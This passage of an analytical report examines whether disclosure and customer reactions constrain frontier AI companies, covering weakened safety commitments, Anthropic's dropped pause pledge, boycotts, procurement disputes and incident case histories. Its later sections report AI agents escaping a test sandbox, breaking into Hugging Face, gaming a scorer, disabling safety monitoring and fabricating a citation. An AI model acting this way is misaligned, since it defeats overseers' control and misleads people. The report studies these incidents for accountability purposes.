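Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also found 173 new commitments. If these are included, the 230 make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Neither figure measures how much safety was gained or lost, since a promise to update a web page counts as much as a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

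Companies were also less open about weakening promises than about strengthening them. They did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about weakenings. A reader might learn that a company had revised its rules on outside testing without learning that it had relaxed them. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to deceive, since changelog writers may be keener to describe what they have added.

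The study's biggest weakness is how it classified changes. Zhu, the only author, wrote the rules. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first round of classification, although Anthropic's frameworks were among those studied. Zhu then reviewed hundreds of the disputed or doubtful cases individually, but no second person classified any changes, and the independent checks all came from versions of Claude.

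In two of those checks, agreement with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change was only moderate, at 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an account was clear or vague.

The lenient rate is especially sensitive to how disputed cases are classified. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined those cases and reclassified many changes from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but it would be 49% if Zhu had counted changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments. It is therefore safer to conclude that companies leave much of what they change unclear than to rely on any single percentage.

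### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its best-known weakening of a published promise, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, summed up how outsiders had understood the pledge: Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them. Anthropic now promises to delay development of the most capable models as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

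Anthropic had already weakened its original pledge, with much less publicity, so the pledge people thought it had dropped in 2026 was stronger than the one it actually had. In 2023 it promised to pause whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the next level of safeguards in place immediately, although a narrower promise to pause training survived until 2026. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, add that the 2024 version broadened a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

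In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that protecting models against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

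Executives put more weight on competition. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred a flexible policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the point of such a pledge is to bind the company when it would rather do something else, and competitors racing ahead were the most predictable reason it would want to break the pledge.

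Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding one could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but outsiders would struggle to verify that.

### What it cost, and what Anthropic offered instead

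Anthropic gave up a promise that was supposed to bind it and offered more information in return. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, as well as a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will grade its own progress. This approach assumes that public scrutiny will affect the company's conduct.

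Reactions were mixed. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Mowshowitz gave the first half of his response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to whether Anthropic had broken its promises. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its own requirements:

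- Pause, and fall behind less careful competitors.
- Keep the pledge but use the footnote to avoid it, which would create an incentive to play down the risk.
- Drop the pledge and explain why.

They preferred the last, though they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, partly because the company had let them believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

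Lost trust is the clearest consequence, and nobody has measured it. Neither Williams and Freund nor Gallagher describes a fine, a lost contract or an investor who withdrew. Anthropic's overall grade in the AI Safety Index was C+ both before and after the change. The law offered critics little help because Anthropic had put its legal commitments under SB 53 in a separate document, the Anthropic Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher calls much thinner than the voluntary policy.

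### Does a published promise bind?

One reading of this episode is that publication worked, because outsiders could compare the old policy with the new one, Anthropic had to defend the change, and its critics could judge the defence. If the pledge had been an internal memo, few people outside the company would have known it was gone. The other reading, closer to Gallagher's, is that a company with a strong reputation for safety publicly abandoned its central promise and carried on much as before.

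The readings are compatible because they concern different steps. Anthropic announced the change itself, so exposure was certain, and it still judged the change worth making. By the deterrence inequality, either the loss it expected from exposure was small or the burden of keeping the pledge looked very large.

The pledge may still have influenced Anthropic before 2026. Anthropic says that it developed better filters for biological and chemical weapons content to comply with its policy, and that it switched on the required safeguards in May 2025. If so, the policy changed the company's conduct while compliance was manageable. But this is the company's own account, and it does not show whether publishing the policy made a difference, since an internal rule enforced by a determined manager might have had the same effect.

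A company that weakens a promise does not always behave less cautiously. Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some had already weakened theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and that September Google DeepMind said it might take competitors' models into account when deciding on a release. Meta had previously said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but in April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's decision, it said it could do so with sufficient safeguards. Whether Anthropic's decision influenced Meta is unknown.

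Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their promises. This would make weakened promises harder to hide, but it may not discourage companies from weakening them. Meta, for example, changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and stated this plainly in its changelog.

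## Whether customers reward or punish AI companies for what they learn

Meta disclosed in its changelog that it might now release models it had once promised to hold back. Such a disclosure reduces a company's sales only if its customers care enough to act. Those customers include consumers who use chatbots, businesses that buy AI for their staff or build products on it, and governments. Researchers have run experiments on consumers, but most of the evidence about businesses and governments comes from contracts, court rulings and the companies' own accounts.

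### What people say they would pay for

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants were given descriptions of AI systems, and some were also shown a label certifying that the system was trustworthy. Those shown the label trusted the system more and said they were more likely to use it, especially when the label listed the principles behind it. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled ones less. Unravelling depends on this reaction, because it requires customers to treat a company's silence as bad news.

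The experiments measured intentions, not purchases, and the first had only 128 participants, mostly living in Germany, who were recruited through social media and direct messages. The experiments also varied the label, not the quality of the AI, so a company might gain just as much from a label it didn't deserve, unless someone independent decided who got one.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how information about AI systems affects people's choice to use them. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Each system had one score for its accuracy and another for the quality of its data, and data quality determined how well the system performed on new cases. Some participants saw neither score, some only the accuracy score, and some both.

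People who saw the accuracy score avoided bad systems much more often. The improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it shrank when bad systems dominated the market. People did not use AI more overall, but they chose better systems when they used it. Those who saw both scores also avoided the bad systems, but they handed only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated.

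This is encouraging for the first half of the action cycle, in which customers use information to choose. It does not test the second half, because none of the bad systems belonged to a company that could have improved them.

Whether people would pay more for a better product is a separate question. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants that June. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company treated their conversations. From these choices Zou, who works for a company called Profound, estimated how much more people would pay each month to avoid three things:

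- $11.20 to stop humans from reviewing their conversations
- $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers
- $2.97 to stop the company from training its models on their conversations

Users seem to do less to protect their privacy than their stated concern would suggest. More than 80% of the users surveyed said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found more willingness to pay when people in an experiment bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the guarantee's theoretical value, but the paper acknowledges that real labels rarely offer such a complete guarantee.

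Both studies measured how much people value protecting themselves, but neither measured whether they would pay for safeguards that protect strangers. Protecting customers can conflict with protecting strangers. Human review is one way to catch somebody using a chatbot to plan an attack, so a customer who pays to avoid review may be paying to remove a safety measure.

Greater trust in Claude did not make it the more widely used assistant. In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%.

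### The week people deleted ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By the next day, OpenAI had announced its own deal with the department. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users responded with a boycott of ChatGPT.

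Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports the reaction using data from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how many people download and use apps. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, to nearly four times Friday's number, and one-star reviews rose 775%. The table gives Lee's US figures, each compared with the day before.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
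|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days. On Monday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude was then the most popular app in the US across all phone systems. The size of the jump is uncertain. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that a second firm, Appfigures, put Saturday's rise at 88% rather than 51%.

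OpenAI lost much less than the uninstall figure suggests. Saturday's fall in downloads only cancelled out Friday's rise. Some of the weekend drop in daily users probably happens every weekend, because many people use ChatGPT for work or study. Daily users were down just 2% from the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's, so if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

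Some of Claude's success came before the dispute's final days. It rose from 124th on Apple's American chart in late January to a little over 20 places from the top by 22 February. News coverage can also increase an app's downloads by itself. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, rose 9% over the same two days. But Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, so at least some of the new interest came from people willing to pay.

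Lee's figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they do not show how long the boycott lasted. In Zou's survey three months later, ChatGPT was still far ahead. Without an earlier survey that used the same method, nobody can say whether Claude's 7% was an improvement.

The episode is also hard to treat as a reward for safety, because people were reacting to who would use the models and for what, not to test results or safeguards. On 24 February, four days before Claude reached the top of Apple's chart, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to hold back inadequately protected models. A revised safety framework is harder to understand and repeat than a refusal to work on killer robots, and there is no sign that this one put many customers off. According to Just Security, people were still celebrating Anthropic when they learned that the US military had already used its model in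 operations in Venezuela and Iran.

### Flattery withdrawn, then demanded back

Customers have also changed how a chatbot behaves, first by helping an update get released and then by getting it withdrawn. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people absurdly. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI later explained that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that users in a trial had liked it.

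That August OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it said was less likely to flatter users, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset. Some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend and found its replacement cold. Within about a day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and a week later the company said it was making GPT-5 warmer.

These reactions quickly affected OpenAI's conduct. They did not depend on a system card, because anyone could see the behaviour by opening the app. But they are no reason to think that customers consistently push towards caution. The people who complained in April and those who protested in August may have been largely different people, and OpenAI gave in to whichever group was loudest at the time.

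Warning customers that a chatbot flatters them may not protect them from its influence, even if they understand the warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot. One group saw no label, one saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, one saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one saw a different warning. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them.

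### What businesses check

Many people use an AI that their employer or school chose. Zou found that only 28% of people with a paid Microsoft Copilot plan had bought it themselves. In principle, businesses should be better than consumers at scrutinizing AI companies, since they have lawyers, security staff and contracts worth a lot of money to the seller.

Those lawyers and security staff mostly protect their own company. In a typical security review, they ask where the supplier stores data, who can read it, whether the supplier trains on it, and whether an outside auditor has checked its controls. These are sensible questions, but the answers would not reveal whether the model could help a stranger make a nerve agent or whether its developer had skipped a test.

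Smaller businesses often have no chance to ask AI companies for better safety testing. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells document-analysis software to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The software runs on another company's AI model, which the business got access to by clicking to accept terms it could not negotiate. It can't demand a better safety test, though it can switch to another provider.

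Nobody seems to have measured how many business customers read system cards, and there is no well-documented case of a company choosing or rejecting a frontier model because of the dangerous abilities reported in its system card. Such cases may have gone undocumented, since businesses seldom explain their purchases in public.

Customers seem to punish AI companies for ordinary disappointments. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which counted as a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes this to people disliking several of the company's models, OpenAI's Astra being impressive, and problems with Fable over how long Anthropic kept customers' data. This is one commentator's reading, not a study of why customers left, but customers could have noticed each of these things or found it in a contract.

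In the best-documented case of businesses acting on public news about an AI company, they acted against the more restrictive company. When Trump issued his order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, early reports indicated that some defence contractors stopped using Claude while others waited to see what would happen. They were worried about losing their own contracts and had learned nothing new about the model's safety.

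### Governments buy for their own reasons

The US government is a customer that can insist on answers. In December 2025 Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies what to request when they buy a large language model:

- the policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

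Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, or for an account of any changes the company made to the model to comply with rules from governments other than the federal one. They should also write the contract so that they can end it if the company refuses to correct a breach, a penalty that most voluntary disclosure lacks.

But the memo requires agencies to judge whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, because it carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". If a company admits in a system card that its model's safeguards against biological misuse are weak, it has still supplied the document, and the admission has no bearing on whether the model is politically neutral. An agency may use the card to compare bids more broadly if it announces this in advance, but it does not have to. The rules also exempt national security systems,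 where a failure could be especially serious, although the memo encourages agencies to follow them there.

Early in 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, went further and tried to use contracts to loosen the restrictions on models. Its first draft of a new clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for all its AI contracts. According to Jenner & Block, another law firm, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable right to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies, such as a rule against mass surveillance.

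GSA removed both provisions in June. The new draft limits the government to the purposes in the contract and the features that ordinary customers can buy. It also lets suppliers leave trade secrets out of the documents they hand over (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The revision therefore protected companies' right to restrict their models and reduced what they had to disclose.

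In 2025, the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. When Anthropic asked for its two exceptions, the department refused and designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic sued over both designations.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about how people should use AI. If governments can do that, companies have a reason to keep such disagreements private, which is the opposite of what advocates of transparency want.

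In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It accepted the department's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The law did not require the department to show that Anthropic meant harm. The court let a customer treat refusals and usage limits as defects, even though they are safeguards when a terrorist is asking.

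The department's objection has some merit, since a commander needs to know that equipment will work. The case still undermines the assumption that a well-informed customer will reward restraint. The department knew exactly what Anthropic would not do and stopped buying for that reason. It also had other suppliers. By May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements covering its classified systems, and Anthropic did not.

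Losing the contract was a small penalty. Anthropic's revenue in February was running at $14 billion a year, so even the full $200 million would have been about 1.4% of one year's sales. By May the rate had passed $47 billion. Hegseth's ban on Anthropic's dealings with contractors could have cost far more. The California ruling blocked that ban, but the department can still remove Claude from its own systems.

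### What investors have shown so far

Economists often measure investors' reactions with an event study, which compares a company's share price after news with the price they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved. AI incidents have given them little to measure so far. Companies such as Google and Microsoft earn money from so many products that one chatbot's failure may hardly affect their share prices, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November 2026.

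Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, shows what the company thinks could hurt it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. One risk is that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the risks also include the Pentagon dispute and Amodei's reputation.

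Anthropic says that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If so, careful companies would share the consequences of a careless rival's mistake. Careful and careless companies alike would then have less reason to spend money on safety than if customers and regulators blamed only the company at fault.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company sold them at $83 and that they closed the first day at $97.17. The next morning they were trading near $88, around the time a Pentagon official repeated on television that the company was a supply chain risk. But they had already fallen from a high of $115.10 the day before, so the remark cannot explain the whole drop and may explain none of it.

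Investors can also press a company to be more careful or less. An analyst at Morningstar advised them to look for disclosure of serious safety incidents, and to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. An investor worried about slower releases or lower earnings may press for fewer safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety, which would make sense if the company expected investors to worry about that.

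Just Security, however, cites a study of 52 listed American companies in which those with formal accountability arrangements for risks to society had steadier share prices. Steady, well-run companies may be more likely to set up such arrangements, so the study does not show that accountability calmed investors.

### What a customer can notice

Chatbot users easily notice flattery, refusals, price and changes in personality, and OpenAI responded to complaints about them within days. But dangerous failures can happen often across a product even though each customer is very unlikely to see one. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously dangerous help once in every million conversations. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it that year. If 100 million people use the chatbot that much, it happens 100,000 times a year.

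Customers who see a model behave harmfully may not complain. Someone who asks for help with a weapon and gets it has no reason, as a customer, to object. The victim may never have used the product, and so may have no business to withdraw from the company.

Other dangers are invisible to customers, who cannot tell from using a chatbot that thieves have copied the model, that an agent escaped its limits during training, or that a manager cut a test short. They find out only if the company, an outside investigator or an employee tells them.

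Customers would notice a verified failure rate if it appeared on the order form. But they might still have to pay a few dollars more a month to protect someone else, and the experiments with labels and prices don't establish how many would.

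## Cases in which exposure was followed by a change

In May 2024, a journalist revealed the terms that OpenAI made departing employees sign, which its customers could not have known about. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week. Cases like this are the most vivid evidence that exposure changes companies, but they are easy to misread because the company might have been about to change anyway.

### Four tests for a case history

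Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that Aster, the imaginary AI company, has never tested its models for biological risks. On Friday Aster announces a testing programme. Nobody can rerun the week without the article, but four questions help to judge whether the article caused the programme:

- Did the change come after the exposure, and how soon?
- What reason did the company give?
- Had the company already planned the change?
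- Did a similar company that nobody had exposed do the same?

A quick response is less likely to be a coincidence. If Aster announces one new safety programme a year, at a random time, the chance that the announcement falls in the week after the article is about 2%, compared with about 40% for the following five months. A slow response is therefore much weaker evidence that the article prompted it.

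A company's stated reason for a change is only partly reliable. Aster would rather say that it cares about safety than that a reporter embarrassed it, so it may leave the article out of its explanation even if the article was decisive. An admission that outside pressure mattered is more credible, because it is unflattering to the company.

Evidence that a company had already planned a change can refute the claim that exposure caused it. If Aster hired biologists a month before the article, the programme would have happened anyway, though the article may have sped it up.

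The comparison with a rival is the hardest to interpret. If Birch, which no reporter has written about, announces the same programme as Aster in the same week, a new law may have caused both decisions. But Birch may also have read the article about Aster and feared similar coverage, in which case the article influenced both companies.

Case histories are also a biased sample, because few people write about exposures that companies ignored. They can show that exposure sometimes changes what a company does, but not how often.

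### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

Altman replied the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause embarrassed him, and that staff had been fixing the exit papers for about a month. He said former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him. On 22 May Vox published some of the company's documents. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to take back their shares and releasing most of them from the ban on criticism.

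OpenAI acted quickly, within six days, and its response expanded as more information came out. Altman's remark about the exit papers suggests that the company had already planned part of the change. But new papers for employees who left later would not have released those who had already signed, and at first Altman offered to help only those who asked.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic made a similar change. That July one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, though it had never tied them to shares. It had been removing them since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's letter. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's embarrassment made Anthropic look at its own contracts. Applied strictly, though, the fourth test counts against exposure here, because Anthropic acted without a scandal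 of its own.

This is the most convincing of the older cases because the company changed its conduct, and the change freed some of the people who know most about the company to talk about it.

### Late safety documents at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The news site TechCrunch reported the omission on 3 April. Google replied that the model was still experimental and that a card would follow once it was generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, two months before the model became generally available on 17 June, so criticism probably led Google to publish it sooner.

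The same criticism did not work on OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. When reporters asked, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. Google had already said that a card was coming, which made it harder for Google to argue that none was needed.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Within a week, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the company in public. xAI published a card on 20 August. In this case there is a strong competing explanation. On 31 July xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the EU's rules for such models took effect on 2 August. The card came less than three weeks after the rules and about five weeks after the criticism. xAI had also been promising a finished safety framework since the winter, and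 it published that on the same day as the card. The criticism may have helped, but the law and the existing plans could explain the card without it.

Both cards were disclosure effects at most, not evidence of more careful testing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a sealed-off environment with the usual safeguards switched off. During the test, AI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

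OpenAI's technical report of 26 August includes an unflattering account of what the company's staff had noticed beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Security staff traced unusual activity to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
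| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI repaired the service, told its maker about a flaw, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown AI agent | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

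The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, after all three early warnings. OpenAI had responded to what it knew internally with a repair and a restart. In its summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company concedes that some of the warnings should have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI went public only a day after it linked its models to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had little to gain by waiting. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. The chance of exposure in the deterrence inequality was therefore close to 1, so the announcement is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats an incident that nobody else has noticed.

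OpenAI first described the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. Three weeks later it published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026).

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI had invited two people from METR and one from Redwood to study how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data.

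METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers would not stop an agent from attacking the scoring.

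OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It could also remove non-public information, although the investigators state that, apart from the cases they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Because the earlier incidents were excluded, the account of who missed the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. The mistakes it admits are probably real, since it had no reason to invent them, but no outsider has checked whether it listed them all.

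In a footnote, the investigators say they were aware that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their findings. Investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to be lenient, and these investigators deserve credit for telling readers about that pressure.

### The pauses and the new monitoring

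Within days of discovering the break-in, OpenAI shut down the family of models mainly responsible for it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the reports came out on 26 August.

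OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on the tests that went wrong. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI calls in staff at any hour and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

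Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and OpenAI says the security work has seriously delayed its research. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have made less burdensome changes than these.

The four tests give a mixed verdict:

- **Order.** The pause and the wider monitoring came after the public learned of the break-in. They also came after OpenAI itself learned how serious it was, and the two events were a day apart.
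- **Reason.** OpenAI named the incident and, separately, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber abilities. It did not mention public pressure.
- **Earlier plans.** OpenAI says that many of its methods for making models behave were in development well before the incident. The monitoring software existed too, but the requirement to use it on all such tests was new.
- **Rivals.** There is no clean comparison, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had incidents of their own that year.

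The order of events would normally be the strongest evidence, but in this case it doesn't distinguish the effect of scrutiny from that of fear. A less alarming incident from the same months is more useful for telling them apart.

### The incident that OpenAI did not announce

From 24 May, OpenAI's agents had also been posting on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. They left about 17,000 posts and used the wiki to share answers to their tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the wiki on 21 June, apparently by hand, and that the posting stopped the next day. This suggests that somebody at the company knew about the posts.

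OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki for another eleven weeks. On 4 September a group of outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, published the posts. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. According to Gizmodo, the company admitted it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

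OpenAI said it had treated misalignment as a research question, to be discussed in system cards, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was a security incident with an established procedure. This explanation is plausible, since the wiki incident did much less damage and OpenAI had already described similar behaviour in general terms. Still, the company told the public about the Hugging Face attack within a day, when a victim had already announced it, and said nothing publicly about the wiki incident, which outsiders had not yet traced.

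The framework was out by 17 September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the framework to disclose six further examples. In one, a model in training left notes 27 times telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model invented a web source to satisfy a request for a citation, a behaviour that OpenAI traced back to October 2025.

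This is the clearest case from 2026 of exposure changing what a company disclosed. The promise came one day after the researchers' report, and the framework followed within two weeks. OpenAI linked the framework to the wiki incident and called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 already had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but that section had not led to a public report about the wiki. OpenAI noted that the industry had no standard, so it was not copying a rival's.

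OpenAI kept disclosing incidents after the embarrassment, at least for a few weeks. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, describes OpenAI's announcement on 20 October that agents doing internal coding work had weakened one of its monitoring systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates the two incidents to 3 and 6 October. OpenAI disclosed them within about two weeks, even though there was no outside victim to force it to.

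However, the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can leave incidents out. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not have covered events like these.

### How long each company took

Other developers had similar incidents, and the news reached the public in different ways.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company told outsiders | What had come first |
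|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Victim on 20 July, public on 21 July | The victim's own announcement on 16 July |
| Anthropic, break-ins at three organisations | From April | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement, nine days earlier |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From 24 May | 5 September | Outside researchers' report on 4 September |
| OpenAI, access to Australia's Medicare system | OpenAI learned of it in August | Australian government on 10 September | The attack on Hugging Face and the reviews that followed |
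| Google | May | September | A press report |
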